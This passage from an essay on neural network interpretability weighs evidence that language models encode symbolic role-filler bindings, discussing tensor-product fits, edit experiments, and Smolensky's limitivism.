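The edits and mosaics show that the parts of the symbolic description correspond to things that affect the output. They are the best reply to the objection that a network's vectors might fit a symbolic equation even though the network computes in some other way, just as a planet's path fits an equation that the planet doesn't solve. If the description only summarised the vectors, there would be no reason to expect it to predict what happens when someone moves "polite" or replaces Beth with Eve.

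The reply has limits. The researchers chose the roles and used tasks that a short symbolic program could do perfectly. Any network that reverses a list must record which letter is where, so the surprising result is that such a simple equation captures how the network records it. McCoy and colleagues note that several binding schemes are special cases of their equation, so a good fit doesn't show which one a network uses. They also describe only the vectors and don't claim that a network calculates tensor products to produce them.

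Fodor and Pylyshyn also required processes that respond to the structure. Qin and colleagues describe a procedure that comes closer to meeting this requirement. It finds a name's place, follows the links to another place and retrieves the name there. They conclude that the models approximate a classical symbol-processing machine, but suspect that much of the models' flexibility comes from the ways they differ from one.

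McCoy and colleagues take a similar position, which Smolensky called limitivism in 1988. On this view, networks approach symbolic systems under ideal conditions but never quite become them. As evidence, McCoy and colleagues cite the edits to GPT-OSS that failed, about one in ten on average. These failures are ambiguous, because an edit can also fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the equation imperfectly. The decoder's improvement from 71 to 96 per cent is better evidence that the real vectors contain an imperfect version of the structure.

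The imperfections could help show how much the symbolic description leaves out. If they are random noise, the description is nearly complete. But if errors increase when a vector holds more pairs or when role vectors overlap, as Smolensky's account predicts, then explaining what the network gets right and wrong would require the vectors' numerical values as well as the symbols.
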